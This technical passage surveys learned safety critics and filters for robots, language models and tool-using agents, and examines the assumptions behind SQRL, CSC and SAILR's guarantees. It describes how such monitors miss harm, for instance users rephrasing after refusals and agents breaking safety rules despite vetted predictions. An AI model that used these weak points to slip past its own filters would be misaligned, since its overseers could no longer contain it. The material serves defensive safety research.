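Low disagreement doesn't prove that a prediction is right, as Seo and colleagues point out. The latent state may also leave out something important. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines what happens when a safe and an unsafe state share a latent code. If the encoder gives a full cup and an empty one the same code, and 5 of 100 recorded moves with that code end in a spill, the filter must either block the 95 harmless moves or allow all 5 spills. A classifier trained on a finished world model can't recover what the encoder has discarded, but designers can try to prevent the loss by including the failure labels in the world model's training or by adding a separate encoder trained on them.

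*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that adapts while the robot is running. The filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation and uses the errors to build a set of plausible latent states. It then acts on the lowest safety value among them. This should help with an unfamiliar bag, but only after the first wrong predictions. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, describes latent filters as useful empirical safeguards without strict guarantees.

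### Predicting how a reply will end

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Here the state is the conversation so far, the action is the next token, and the failure is a harmful reply. The action can also be a whole reply or a tool call, which is a command to other software. While the language model is only writing, the program doesn't need a world model, because adding a token to the text gives the next state exactly. The uncertainty is in which tokens the language model will choose later.

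Many moderation systems classify text that already exists, so, like the classifier that recognizes fallen robots, they may respond only once the harm has appeared. A predictive critic can give a high risk score to a harmless opening sentence if the model is likely to continue it with something harmful. The critic often takes as input the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model computes its next token, so it needs little extra computation.

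These critics differ in how far ahead they predict. *ForeSight* (2026) uses the hidden states after the first token to predict whether the finished reply will be harmful. *AERIC* (2026) predicts whether harmful text will begin within a short horizon. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tests this kind of prediction by generating many continuations of each reply that is still safe and comparing the critic's score for the reply with the share of its continuations that become unsafe. The results indicate that the hidden states contain some information about text the model hasn't written yet.

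A program can use the score in the same way as a robot's filter. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) checks each new piece of text, resamples if the critic rejects it, and uses the best-scoring candidate if none passes. The critic's errors can therefore let a bad candidate through in the same way.

### A safety budget for each reply

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, give every reply a cost budget. A separate model, the cost model, assigns a cost $c_t$ to harmful text, and the program tracks the remaining budget

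$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0=10.$$

Dividing by the discount $\gamma$ expresses the remaining budget in terms of the next step. The InferenceGuard method trains a small critic on the language model's hidden states and the remaining budget. One output predicts whether any budget will be left at the end, and the other predicts how helpful the finished reply will be.

The unmodified language model generates five replies to each training prompt, and the cost model scores them to produce the critic's training data. Because these replies are complete, the critic learns from their final outcomes without a Bellman equation. It predicts the risk of unfiltered replies, so it may overstate the risk once InferenceGuard is running.

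When writing a reply, the program samples several short blocks of text and keeps the most promising ones. A block gets a large penalty if the predicted probability of staying within the budget is 0.5 or less. Otherwise, the program ranks it by predicted helpfulness. At the end of the reply, the program checks the actual remaining budget.

Ji and colleagues tested the method on a standard set of safety prompts. Replies stayed within the budget 91.04% of the time with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and every time with Beaver-7B, which already had it. These were the highest rates among the methods compared, including one that generated several complete replies and chose the best under the same budget. However, the same cost model labelled the training data and measured the results, so any harmful text it failed to recognize counted as safe in both.

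The phrase "almost surely safe" in the title refers to a theorem. The best policy under an infinite penalty for using up the budget would keep its replies within the budget with probability one, provided its expected cost was finite. InferenceGuard only approximates that policy, using an approximate critic and a limited number of samples, and about 9% of Alpaca's replies exceeded the budget.

### When text controls a machine

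A chatbot can usually refuse a request without causing damage, but a driving program that refuses to steer may hit an obstacle. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore train a reachability critic that also supplies a fallback action. The critic, ReGuard, is a small language model with one billion parameters. It reads a text description of the situation and predicts a margin for every possible next token. In their driving simulation, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge.

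ReGuard applies a discount only between movements of the car, not between tokens, because the car stays still while the model writes. A longer instruction therefore doesn't make a collision seem further away.

In the main driving test, the model chose whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows how often each controller reached the goal or failed when it made all the steering decisions. "Judge" means a language model that scored single answers during training.

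| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Critic with the exact state of the car | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained by a judge with the correct answers | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| Policy trained by a judge without them | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard performed fairly close to the critic that received the exact state. But it recognized only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback policy could not recover, so it often overestimated that policy's ability to recover.

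Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard as a filter for three other language models. They compared it with a classifier trained to predict whether the next action would immediately cause a collision. That classifier stopped the simulation when it detected danger, which gave it the lowest failure rate but no more successes than the unfiltered models. Adding a good fallback policy hardly helped, because the classifier triggered it too late. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

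A shopping task provides much weaker evidence. The program could remove up to five items from a cart to bring it under a $50 budget. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, and so did GPT-4o without extra training. The model ReGuard was built from succeeded with five.

### Agents that use tools

Most checks for agents that work with files, websites or accounts still concern the present action or a record of past ones. *ToolSafe* (2026) uses the conversation so far to judge each proposed tool call before the agent executes it. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) train a simple classifier on a model's hidden states to detect harm in recorded sequences of actions. The classifier averaged 80.7 out of 100 on six benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for the best openly available guard model. These scores do not measure how early it can predict harm.

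*SafePred* (2026) uses a language model as the world model. The model describes the likely short-term and long-term consequences of an action, and the agent takes this forecast into account. The paper reports better safety in its tests, but concludes from an analysis of failures that the method depends on the model's reasoning and on a well-written safety policy.

The improvement may not come from the forecasts themselves. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in two environments. Adding more prediction didn't consistently improve safety, and it could reduce task completion while making the agents much more expensive to run. Agents sometimes violated safety rules after receiving predictions that had passed a check. Safety gains sometimes persisted even when the researchers corrupted the predictions, possibly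 because any warning makes an agent more hesitant. Studies of such guardrails should therefore include a comparison with scrambled forecasts. A filter with a numerical threshold avoids part of this problem because the program, not the agent, determines the response to the score.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) reduces the problem to a few yes-or-no facts chosen by an engineer, which could include whether a backup exists. The method uses logs of how tool calls change these facts to compute an upper bound on the probability of irreversible harm, at a chosen confidence level, for any agent that acts through the filter. The tests used a scripted agent and three language models. The filter can't distinguish situations that differ only in something the chosen facts leave out, and latent states have the same limitation.

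### What is different about language

A fall is easy to verify, but labels for harmful replies often come from a judge model, which can be wrong. Suppose 1% of replies are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of these along with 2% of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 replies, it will flag nine harmful and about 20 harmless replies, so roughly two thirds of the failure labels will be wrong. A critic trained on these labels also learns to predict the judge's mistakes. The driving test showed how much worse a policy can become when its judge lacks the correct answers. Pandya and colleagues avoid such labels by using measured outcomes, but this requires a simulator, which many tasks lack.

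The number of possible actions is also much larger. ReGuard's language model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about $10^{255}$ possible sequences of 50 tokens. A filter can't search them all, and it can't adjust a token slightly, as it can a motor command. ReGuard therefore considers only the most likely tokens, which together make up 90% of the original model's probability, and InferenceGuard considers only text that the original model has proposed. If all the likely continuations are harmful, both methods may fail to find a safe one.

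People also respond to what the program does. In another of Pandya and colleagues' tests, ReGuard advised a driver simulated by a second language model. The failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4% with an ordinary driver, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% with one who ignored advice that didn't sound urgent. ReGuard's prompt already contained the correct steering action, so the test measured only how well ReGuard could persuade the driver.

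A user may also reword a request after a refusal. If a filter misses 5% of harmful attempts, and each attempt is independent, at least one of 20 attempts will get through 64% of the time. Ji and colleagues leave such deliberate attacks to future work. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) trains on longer conversations, some with the turn where the failure occurs marked, and uses a language model to insert exchanges that make the build-up more gradual. Such conversations can teach a critic to recognize a slow approach to harm, but they don't show how real users change their requests after the filter blocks them.

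## What the guarantees for safe exploration assume

The theorem behind InferenceGuard covers an ideal policy that the program only approximates, and theorems about safety critics for robots have similar gaps. A designer relying on such a theorem needs to know which quantity it bounds, what it assumes, and whether the published experiments met those assumptions. Some assumption is always necessary, because no learning rule can guarantee zero failures for a robot that discovers danger only by failing.

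### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a robot starts on a narrow platform and has to step left or right. In one possible world it falls if it steps left, and in the other it falls if it steps right. Before the first step, the robot has no data to distinguish the two worlds, so any algorithm steps left with the same probability $p$ in both. The robot then falls with probability $p$ in the first world and $1-p$ in the second, and at least one of these is 0.5 or more. If there are ten possible actions and only one is safe, the robot falls on its first step with probability at least 0.9 in at least one of the ten possible worlds.

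Knowing one safe action removes this problem, but limiting the risk of a fall can then keep the robot from its goal. Suppose the robot can safely stand still, and its only way to the goal is a lunge, which is harmless in one world and causes a fall in the other. Its records are identical in both worlds until it lunges, so it has the same probability of ever lunging in each. If the designer limits that probability to 0.05, the robot falls in at most 5% of training runs where the lunge is dangerous, but it also never reaches the goal in at least 95% of runs where the lunge is harmless.

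*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) gives the general form of this conflict. Without further assumptions, no learner can stay within a cost limit in every episode with high probability and also bring its average loss of reward towards zero. This is true even in a multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state and a few actions whose payoffs are unknown.

A learner that is allowed to fail a few times can do better. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) presents an algorithm that, given enough exploration, finds every unsafe arm of a bandit in a finite expected number of rounds. A related algorithm finds the unsafe state-action pairs of a Markov decision process in a finite expected number of steps. In the bandit setting, using fewer rounds raises the probability of discarding safe arms by mistake.

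### SQRL's theorem about a perfect critic

SQRL avoids the two-world problem by letting the agent fail in a pretraining task. Srinivasan and colleagues then prove a limit on the risk of every policy that the agent uses during fine-tuning. They assume that:

- the critic gives the exact risk of every state and action that the agent has experienced;
- an action leads directly to a failure state either with a probability above the threshold $\epsilon$ or not at all;
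- the pretraining data cover every state and action that the agent meets during fine-tuning;
- in every state that isn't a failure, some action has a chance of leading to another state that isn't a failure.

The filter removes every action with a score of $\epsilon$ or more, and the theorem concludes that the filtered policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge0} g^t c(s_t)\right] < \epsilon.$$

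A policy's risk in a state is the average score of the actions it may take there, so if all of those scores are below $\epsilon$, the risk is too. Srinivasan and colleagues prove this main step by contradiction, since a risk of $\epsilon$ or more would require an action that the filter has already removed.

The critic's scores equal the true risks only if the critic is exact. If it underestimates every risk by up to 0.05, a threshold of 0.1 on its scores limits the true risk only to 0.15.

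The assumption about safe actions is meant to ensure that the filter always leaves the policy an action to take. It is very strong when the dynamics are deterministic, because a robot that can always step to another state that isn't a failure can avoid failure forever. The assumption therefore rules out every doomed state, such as that of a car moving too fast to stop before a wall. If the dynamics are random, however, the assumption is too weak. On an icy ledge where every action has a 20% chance of causing a fall, the assumption holds because every action may also lead to a safe state. But at SQRL's discount of 0.7, each action scores at least $0.7\times0.2=0.14$, and the filter removes them all. Srinivasan and colleagues fix this at the end of their proof by requiring that at least one action the policy might choose scores below the threshold.

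Coverage matters because the published procedure freezes the critic after pretraining, so it can't learn about new states and actions. But Srinivasan and colleagues' problem setup allows the target task to have different dynamics, and coverage doesn't help in that case.

The ban on rare failures is needed because the policy changes during fine-tuning. Suppose a fast step causes a fall 6% of the time, and the pretraining policy always walked slowly and safely after a fast step. The critic correctly scores the fast step at $0.7\times0.06=0.042$, so the filter allows it. During fine-tuning, the policy learns to walk fast all the time, and its discounted risk rises to 0.123, above the limit of 0.1. The averaging argument fails here because the critic's scores are for the pretraining policy, which the robot no longer follows.

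The assumption excludes this case, since it requires that a fast step either never causes a fall or causes one more than 10% of the time. An action that leads directly to failure with probability $P$ scores at least $0.7P$, whatever the policy does next. The filter is therefore certain to remove it only if $P$ is at least $0.1/0.7$, or about 0.143, so the assumption as printed is slightly too weak for a discounted score. If the assumption used 0.143 instead of 0.1, the filter would remove every action that could lead directly to failure, and the robot would never fail. Many machines don't satisfy such an assumption, because their actions often carry small risks.

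### What a discounted limit allows

SQRL's theorem limits a discounted risk. A failure within $n$ steps contributes at least $g^n$ to the sum, so the theorem implies only that

$$P(\text{failure within } n \text{ steps}) < \frac{\epsilon}{g^n}.$$

With a threshold of 0.1 and a discount of 0.7, this limit is 0.29 for three steps and 0.85 for six. From seven steps on, it exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out. A robot with a 4.7% risk of falling on every step would satisfy the discounted limit, yet it would have a 38% chance of falling within ten steps, and the quadruped's episodes had 500.

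Srinivasan and colleagues say they make the four assumptions in their analysis but not in their experiments. Their critic was a neural network trained with next actions from the unfiltered policy, so even its training target differed from the quantity in the proof. When no candidate passed, the agent still executed one, which violates the theorem's conditions. SQRL's low fall rates are evidence about how well the method works, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

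### CSC's limit for each policy update

Bharadhwaj and colleagues don't assume an exact critic. They prove a limit on the failure probability after each policy update, which depends on how much the critic overestimates risk and how far the policy moves. With high probability,

$$V_C^{\text{new}} \;\le\; \chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-g} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;g\,A_{\max}}{(1-g)^2}.$$

Here $\chi$ is the accepted failure rate and $\zeta$ is the error in measuring the old policy's failure rate. An action's extra risk is its score minus the old policy's average score in the same state, and $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates this extra risk. The update may change the policy by at most $\delta$, measured as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical policies. $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average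 extra risk.

The proof combines four steps:

1. The difference in discounted risk between the two policies equals $1/(1-g)$ times the average extra risk of the new policy's actions. This identity is the performance difference lemma. The average covers the states that the new policy visits.
2. The program has data only from the states that the old policy visited. Using those instead introduces an error of at most $2gA_{\max}/(1-g)^2$ times the average difference between the policies' action probabilities, which is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. The product is the last term of the formula.
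3. The filter passes an action only if its score is at most $(1-g)(\chi-f)$, where $f$ is the old policy's measured failure rate. The extra risk is never larger than the score. Multiplying by $1/(1-g)$ and adding $f$ therefore gives at most $\chi$.
4. The measured rate can be too low by $\zeta$, which the proof adds. The critic overestimates the extra risk by $\Delta$, so the proof subtracts $\Delta/(1-g)$.

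The limit $\chi$ is useful only if the last two terms of the formula cancel, or if the overestimate is larger than the amount added by changing the policy.

### Putting in CSC's own settings

CSC uses a discount of 0.99 and a step limit of 0.01. The last term is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times0.99}{0.01^2}\,A_{\max} \approx 1{,}400\,A_{\max}.$$

The factor is so large because a different action at one step can change the states at all later steps. At this discount, about 100 steps matter, and each can affect about 100 others. If the new policy's actions are 0.01 riskier on average in just one state, the term is 14, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. To keep the term below 0.03, the average extra risk would have to stay below about 0.00002 in every state.

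Nobody knows $A_{\max}$ before the update, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the worst-case value of 2. To certify a failure rate of at most $\chi$, they then need

$$\Delta > \frac{2\sqrt{2\delta}\,g}{1-g} + (1-g)\zeta,$$

which is more than 28 with these settings. But they cap scores at 1, so two scores in the same state differ by at most 1 and the extra risk can't be overestimated by more than 2. A tighter worst case of $A_{\max}=1$ follows from the same cap and lowers the requirement to 14, which is still impossible.

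Raising every score equally doesn't increase $\Delta$ either, because an extra risk is a difference between scores in the same state. The critic has to raise the scores of the new policy's actions relative to the old policy's. CSC's conservative penalty does this only to the extent that the policies differ. In the one-state calculation from the section on caution, the relative increase is $\alpha(\sum_a\pi(a)^2/\beta(a)-1)$. If the buffer contains only actions from the old policy, the step limit keeps the term in parentheses near $2\delta=0.02$. With CSC's penalty weight of 0.5, one update therefore gives an overestimate of about 0.01.

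The paper's condition on the weight $\alpha$ divides by the same kind of ratio minus one, so $\alpha$ has to grow as successive policies become more alike. Without the cap, the one-state example would need a weight of roughly 1,400. Smaller policy steps don't help, because they reduce the required overestimate in proportion to $\sqrt{\delta}$ but the overestimate produced by the penalty in proportion to $\delta$. Older data in the buffer would make the ratio larger, but the overestimate still couldn't exceed the cap.

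### Actions that fail the check

The proof also requires every executed action to pass the threshold. When no candidate passes, CSC's fallback executes an action that fails it. This is common early in training and certain whenever the measured failure rate exceeds the limit. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation violates the guarantee early in training, while the critic is inaccurate. They report that the guarantee holds for most of training, but their evidence is that failure rates fell below the limit, which doesn't show that the theorem's conditions were met.

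Another gap in the proof is that the filter checks actions drawn from the old policy, but the proof applies the same limit to the average over the new policy's actions. The new policy may put more probability on actions that the filter never checked.

Measuring the failure rate accurately also takes many episodes. If the true rate is 0.03, estimating it to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 1,100. In the theorem as printed, the error shrinks in proportion to the number of samples, but sampling error normally shrinks in proportion to the square root of that number, as it does in the paper's own proof about total failures.

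Finally, the paper defines $V_C$ as the undiscounted probability of failure, but the formulas it uses for policy changes apply to discounted sums. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that fails at step 350 of every 500-step episode has a discounted risk of $0.99^{350}$, or just under 0.03, so it would satisfy a limit of 0.03 on discounted risk.

### Total failures and lost reward

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit the total number of failures over training by shrinking the accepted failure rate in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ counts the policy updates and one episode follows each update. If the accepted rate is $0.3/\sqrt{t}$, the accepted failures over 10,000 episodes add up to about 60. At a constant rate of 0.03, they would add up to 300 and keep growing at the same pace.

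Errors in measuring the failure rate add more. The proof assumes that these errors shrink as the agent revisits each combination of state and action, and it concludes that after $T$ steps the total number of failures is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|\,T},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of possible states and actions. It also leaves out the term for moving the policy, which is valid only if the overestimate outweighs that term after every update. That again requires an overestimate above 28 in the worst case.

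An agent can't fail more than $T$ times in $T$ steps, so the limit adds information only when it is smaller than $T$. Ignoring constants, that requires more steps than there are state-action pairs. With six state variables and two action variables, each divided into ten levels, there are 100 million pairs. At 50 steps per second, the limit would become informative only after 23 days of continuous running. CSC's test robots have continuous states and actions, so the number of pairs is infinite and the limit gives no information about them. The experiments also kept the accepted failure rate constant.

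A further theorem bounds the shortfall from the best possible return after $T$ updates by the sum of three terms. Two shrink in proportion to $1/T$. The third is the average Lagrange multiplier, the weight on risk in the policy's objective, multiplied by a factor $K$ and divided by the learning rate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that this term is limited because the multiplier decreases during training. But the term doesn't vanish if the multiplier settles at a positive value, as it must when the task requires a lasting penalty.

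The printed value of $K$ can be as large as 5,600 with CSC's settings. Elsewhere, the appendix treats the third term as negative for the same discount and almost any step limit, which would mean the safety constraint speeds up learning. The theorem is therefore weak support for the claim that safety reduces reward only slightly, although rewards in the experiments were comparable or better.

### Comparing actions with a backup policy

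A safe backup policy gives the designer a different starting point, because the filter only has to prevent the robot from becoming much less safe than the backup. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, call their method SAILR. Its critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the discounted risk of taking an action and following the backup policy $b$ afterwards. The filter vetoes the action if

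$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b) > \eta,$$

where $Q(s,b)$ is the average score of the backup's own actions in that state and $\eta$ is a small allowance. After a veto, the backup acts.

During training, the discounted risk of the filtered policy is at most

$$Q(s_0,b) + \frac{\eta+\sigma}{1-g}.$$

This limit holds for any task policy and any dynamics, as long as a robot that has failed can't return to a safe state. The critic's inconsistency, $\sigma$, is the most by which an action's score may fall below the discounted score expected at the next step, where failed states score 1. If $\sigma=0$, the critic never underestimates the backup's risk, though it may overestimate it.

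The proof starts from the case where the backup controls the robot throughout, which gives a predicted risk of $Q(s_0,b)$. If the filtered policy chooses the first action instead, the predicted risk rises by at most $\eta+\sigma$. Letting it choose the second action as well adds at most $g(\eta+\sigma)$, and the bound shrinks by another factor of $g$ for each later action, so the total increase is at most $(\eta+\sigma)/(1-g)$. The allowance for a whole attempt in the section on thresholds is a sum of the same kind of differences, measured relative to the safest policy.

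The backup only has to be safe from the robot's starting states. If the robot reaches a state where a fall is certain, every action has the same score as the backup, so the filter stops intervening. Wagener and colleagues argue that filters with a threshold on the score itself, such as those of SQRL, CSC and Recovery RL, can be too cautious in such states. Their rule always permits at least one action, because the lowest-scoring action can't score above the backup's average. On the icy ledge, where a fixed threshold rules out every action, the robot could still choose any action about as safe as the backup's.

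The critic still has to be very accurate. At a discount of 0.99, an allowance of 0.0003 per step adds up to 0.03. If the critic can be wrong by up to $e$ anywhere, $\sigma$ can grow by almost $2e$, so an error of 0.00015 can add almost another 0.03 to the limit. But the limit worsens in proportion to the error, and the designer can obtain it without assuming a perfect critic.

### Removing the filter after training

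Wagener and colleagues also bound the risk once the designer removes the filter. During training, a veto ends the attempt and gives the task policy a reward of −1. Since a permitted action always exists, the best policy under these rules never triggers a veto. A policy with a nearly optimal return triggers few vetoes, so removing the filter hardly changes its behavior. The added risk is at most the policy's shortfall in return divided by the size of the penalty.

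This is a demanding condition when rewards are large. If each step earns up to 1 and the discount is 0.99, returns can reach 100. A policy that falls short by 1, or 1% of this maximum, could have an added risk of 1, so the theorem rules nothing out. Raising the penalty to 100 would reduce the added risk to 0.01 for the same shortfall, but the theorem would then allow a larger loss of reward compared with an unfiltered policy. Apart from the shortfall itself, the allowed loss would rise from 101 to 200 times the discounted probability that the unfiltered policy would trigger a veto.

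The experiments tested SAILR on a simulated point robot that had to follow a circle without leaving a smaller region, and on a HalfCheetah that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. The critics were fitted networks, simple rules or simulations of the backup policy in a dynamics model, and some of these models were deliberately inaccurate. Instead of a failure label, the critics used a graded cost that rose near the unsafe region, which made the filter more cautious. On HalfCheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the comparison methods, one of which used a conservative critic like CSC's.

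One HalfCheetah experiment tested a condition of the theorem with a filter that judged each action only by the body's predicted height one step later. The robot never violated the constraint during training but was consistently unsafe once the filter was removed. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the filter sometimes blocked every action, so the policy couldn't learn to avoid being blocked. Filters that planned several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe after the filters were removed. The paper describes these filters as likely to satisfy the condition on the critic, so the result supports the assumptions but doesn't prove that they hold.

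### How a known safe policy pays for exploration

A backup also allows stricter guarantees if its expected cost is below the limit. Suppose the designer accepts a failure rate of 0.05 and has a backup policy with a known rate of 0.01. The robot can then use an unknown policy in a randomly chosen 4% of episodes. Even if the unknown policy always fails, the overall rate is $0.96\times0.01+0.04$, just under 0.05. If data from these episodes show that the new policy is safer than this worst case, the robot can use it more often. If the backup's rate were exactly 0.05, the robot could not try an unknown policy without risking a rate above the limit.

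In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), a learner that is given a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose expected constraint cost is below the limit, tries to keep every episode's policy within the limit, with high probability, while its average loss of reward shrinks. If the learner knows only that such a policy exists and what its expected constraint cost is, it aims to bound the total violation instead. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* points out that many real applications have a strictly safe policy, such as doing nothing.

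Zero constraint violation doesn't mean zero failures here, because the constraint limits only an expected cost.

### Smoothness, known dynamics and prior beliefs

Measuring a safety margin can reveal danger before a robot fails, provided the margin changes gradually between nearby states. The distance to a wall changes gradually as the robot moves, but the force on its bumper jumps at contact. Suppose the margin changes by at most 2 for each unit of distance between states. If the robot measures a margin of 0.5, all states within 0.25 units are safe. The robot can move to the edge of that region, measure again and expand the region without failing. A label that records only whether the robot failed doesn't provide the margin needed for this calculation.

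Wagener and colleagues note that most control theory methods need such assumptions, including smoothness or ergodicity (roughly, that the robot can always get back to where it was). Bharadhwaj and colleagues list others, including known dynamics and an initial set of safe states with a default safe policy. A designer who knows the dynamics can calculate where a lunge leads before the robot tries it, which removes the two-world problem if the model is right. The certificates for linear filters in the section on barrier functions rely on such a model.

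A designer can also start from a prior belief about which worlds are likely. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes an algorithm that uses such a belief to explore at a chosen safety level. Enforcing the safety constraint exactly is NP-hard (no known method solves all cases efficiently), so the algorithm constrains a lower bound on safety that is easier to compute. In the lunge example, if the designer believed the lunge was dangerous with probability 0.01, a safety level of 0.99 would permit it. The guarantee holds only on average over the worlds the designer considers possible, so it offers no protection if the lunge is in fact dangerous.

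More recent work on learned filters still relies on strong assumptions. The result about FAITH's best return, described earlier, assumes a perfect filter, which leaves every safe policy unchanged and makes every filtered policy safe. The result sets no limit on failures, and Zhang and colleagues write that it is "not a guarantee for the deployed controller", because their learned filter only approximates a perfect one. Wu and colleagues' theorem about two competing robots also assumes perfect filters.

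The table compares the results for the methods with published experiments.

| Result | What it limits | Main assumptions | Did the experiments meet them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL, during fine-tuning | Discounted risk of each filtered policy | Exact critic, no rare failures, full coverage, a safe action in every safe state | No, and Srinivasan and colleagues don't claim that they did |
| CSC, after each update | Discounted risk of the new policy | Every executed action passes; the overestimate outweighs the policy change | No; the worst case needs an overestimate above 28, and the fallback executes actions that fail the check |
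| CSC, whole training run | Total number of failures | The conditions for each update, a shrinking failure limit, finitely many states and actions | No; the tasks were continuous and the limit was constant |
| SAILR, during training | Discounted risk with the filter on | A backup that is safe from the start, a nearly consistent critic | Plausible for the filters that planned ahead, but unproven |
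| SAILR, after training | Discounted risk with the filter removed | The same conditions, a permitted action in every state, a nearly optimal policy | Probably not for the one-step filter, whose policy was unsafe alone |
| FAITH | Best achievable return, not failures | A perfect filter and deterministic dynamics | No; the filter was a learned approximation |

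## Testing a safety critic

None of these guarantees covers a trained neural critic in practice, so a designer has to measure how well it works. It is best to test the critic alone before adding the filter, because the filter prevents many of the failures that would reveal the critic's errors. Tests under changed conditions come last.

### The critic alone

The first test needs failures recorded with the filter off and kept out of the critic's training data. The designer checks the critic's score at several steps before each failure. For example, the designer might have recordings of 200 falls by a walking robot and use a threshold of 0.1.

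| Steps before the fall | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with a score at or below 0.1 | 2% | 6% | 15% | 45% | 80% |

If the robot needs ten steps to regain its balance, the filter would miss 15% of the falls it could have prevented, rather than 2%. The 80% miss rate at 40 steps may not be a fault, because a robot that trips over a cable was not in danger 40 steps earlier. The designer can find the last step at which a fall was avoidable by restarting a simulator from each recorded state and running the best available fallback.

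An average warning time can't replace this table. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju and colleagues average the warning time only over the falls that the critic predicted. A critic that gives 30 steps' notice of half the falls and misses the rest would therefore get the same average as one that gives 30 steps' notice of every fall. They also compute the rates of missed falls and false alarms from the last five steps only, to be fair to a competitor with a shorter horizon, so the miss rates don't show how many falls the critic detects half a second ahead.

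False alarms are harder to count, because one safe outcome doesn't prove that an alarm was wrong. An action with a 20% risk of a fall still ends safely four times out of five. In a simulator, the designer can estimate the risk by repeating the vetoed action from the same state 100 times and counting how often the robot falls. Even a false alarm rate of 1% per step causes an average of five needless vetoes in a 500-step episode.

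The next test is calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk. The designer can compare a fixed-horizon score directly with how often a failure followed, as described earlier. For a discounted score, each step counts as $g^T$ if a failure followed $T$ steps later and zero if none did, where $g$ is the discount. Among steps with similar scores, the average of these values should match the score. Suppose 1,000 steps from separate episodes score about 0.10 at a discount of 0.9, and 300 of them lead to a fall five steps later while the rest lead to none. The average is $0.3\times0.9^5\approx0.18$, so the critic underestimates the risk by almost half. After each scored step, the recording must follow the policy whose future the critic predicts, which for some critics is the fallback.

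Averaging a critic's error over all steps can hide large errors on the dangerous ones. If 98% of steps are harmless and correctly score near zero, an error of 0.3 on the other 2% adds only 0.006 to the average. Good calibration isn't enough either. If 2% of steps lead to a fall, a critic that gives every step a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish safe steps from dangerous ones.

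### Comparison with an exact safe set

In a system with two or three state variables, a program can compute the safe set exactly and compare the critic with it. The car that brakes at 2 m/s² needs $v^2/4$ meters to stop. If the critic has instead learned the safe set for a car that brakes at 2.2 m/s², it accepts any distance above $v^2/4.4$. Over speeds up to 10 m/s and distances up to 30 m, it wrongly accepts only 2.5% of all states. But if the task policy keeps accelerating and the filter intervenes only when the car reaches the edge of the learned set, the car hits the wall every time. The designer should therefore report errors near the boundary separately from the overall error rate.

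Larger systems rarely have an exact answer, but a map of the critic's scores can still reveal faults. Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted these scores over navigation mazes for movements in four directions. Just above a wall, the critic correctly scored moving down as more dangerous than moving up. Four identical maps would have shown that the critic was ignoring the action. Raising the discount factor widened the dangerous zone around each obstacle, and at the highest value safe and unsafe places were hard to tell apart.

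Bethell and colleagues measured this kind of blurring by comparing predicted cost maps with the true ones on CarGoal2. The conservative critic had the largest error in the sharpness of the hazards' edges, 3.02, compared with 2.50 for the plain critic and 2.16 for their own. This is consistent with the conservative critic's poor estimate of the slope.

### Critic and filter together

Once the filter is on, the designer needs to measure at least four things: failures during learning, failures afterwards, the share of actions that the filter changes, and the task reward. The designer needs the last two to detect a filter that prevents all failures by vetoing every action, so that the robot never moves.

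Comparing only final failure rates can also favor the wrong method. Suppose one robot falls 2,000 times during training and in 0.5% of attempts afterwards, while another falls 40 times during training and in 1% of attempts afterwards. The first robot has the lower final failure rate, but both would have to make more than 392,000 further attempts before the first had fewer total falls.

Combining safety and success in one number causes different problems. Recovery RL's main measure is

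$$\frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{violations}+1},$$

where both counts accumulate over all episodes since training on the task began. The ratio can rise because the robot succeeds more often or because it violates the constraint less often, so very different robots can have the same ratio.

| Robot | Successes | Violations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 299 | 29 | 10 |
| B | 99 | 9 | 10 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 10 |

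Averaging the ratio of successes to violations over training runs gives great weight to lucky runs. If nine runs have a ratio of 10 and a tenth has 299 successes and no violations, the average is 39, because adding one to each count to avoid dividing by zero gives the tenth run a ratio of 300. Thananjeyan and colleagues also publish the separate counts, which are more informative. In the block task with a moving obstacle, for example, Recovery RL succeeded less often than the best other method.

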